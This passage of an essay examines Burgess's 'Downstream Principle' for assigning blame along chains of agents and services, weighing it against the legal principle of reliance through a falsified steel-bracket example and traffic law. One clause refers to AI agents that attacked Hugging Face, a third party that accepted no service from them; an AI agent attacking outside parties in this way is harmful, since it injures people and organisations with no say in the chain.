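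The inference from control to responsibility is weaker. Only the purchasing agent may have been able to decide whether to accept the brackets, but only the supplier could decide whether to lie about them. Chockler and Halpern's formula confirms that both decisions were necessary for the accident, and the Downstream Principle assigns responsibility to the later one. The principle has the same problem as a rule that blames whoever had the last chance to prevent the accident.

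It would also revive the general duty of mistrust that German courts abandoned in the 1930s. Other drivers implicitly promise a driver with a green light that they will stop, but she would again have to slow down for every side road. Burgess does allow agents to rely on implicit promises, and says that someone with eyes in effect promises to be able to see. But if the driver keeps all the responsibility, she can no more complain when another car runs the red light than Kant's neighbours could have complained if he had overslept.

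Sellers also have less incentive to be careful, because they can save money by leaving the checking to buyers. Burgess observes that terms and conditions often transfer responsibility for safe use to the user. Providers can impose these terms more easily than users can refuse them, which is one reason the European Union does not let manufacturers contract out of liability to injured people.

The hardest case for the Downstream Principle is the injured customer, who is furthest downstream. Burgess writes that the end user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the chain of services, but also that the AI agent must shield the end user from harm and resolve any problems involving third parties. The customer's claim against the company rests on the second statement, which does not follow from the freedom to refuse an offer. That freedom also does not help a victim like Hugging Face,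 which accepted no service from the agents that attacked it.

Burgess leaves room for a compromise. He thinks the balance of blame might shift if an agent's owner ran it under negligent policies for making or accepting promises. That brings back the legal question of how much care each side owed, to which the principle of reliance is one answer. The two views can then apply to different decisions, one to planning and the other to assigning fault. The company should plan as if the supplier might fail, and keep a second source of brackets. If the supplier lies about the steel, a court should still put most of the fault on the supplier, and require the company to answer to the customer for its own product.
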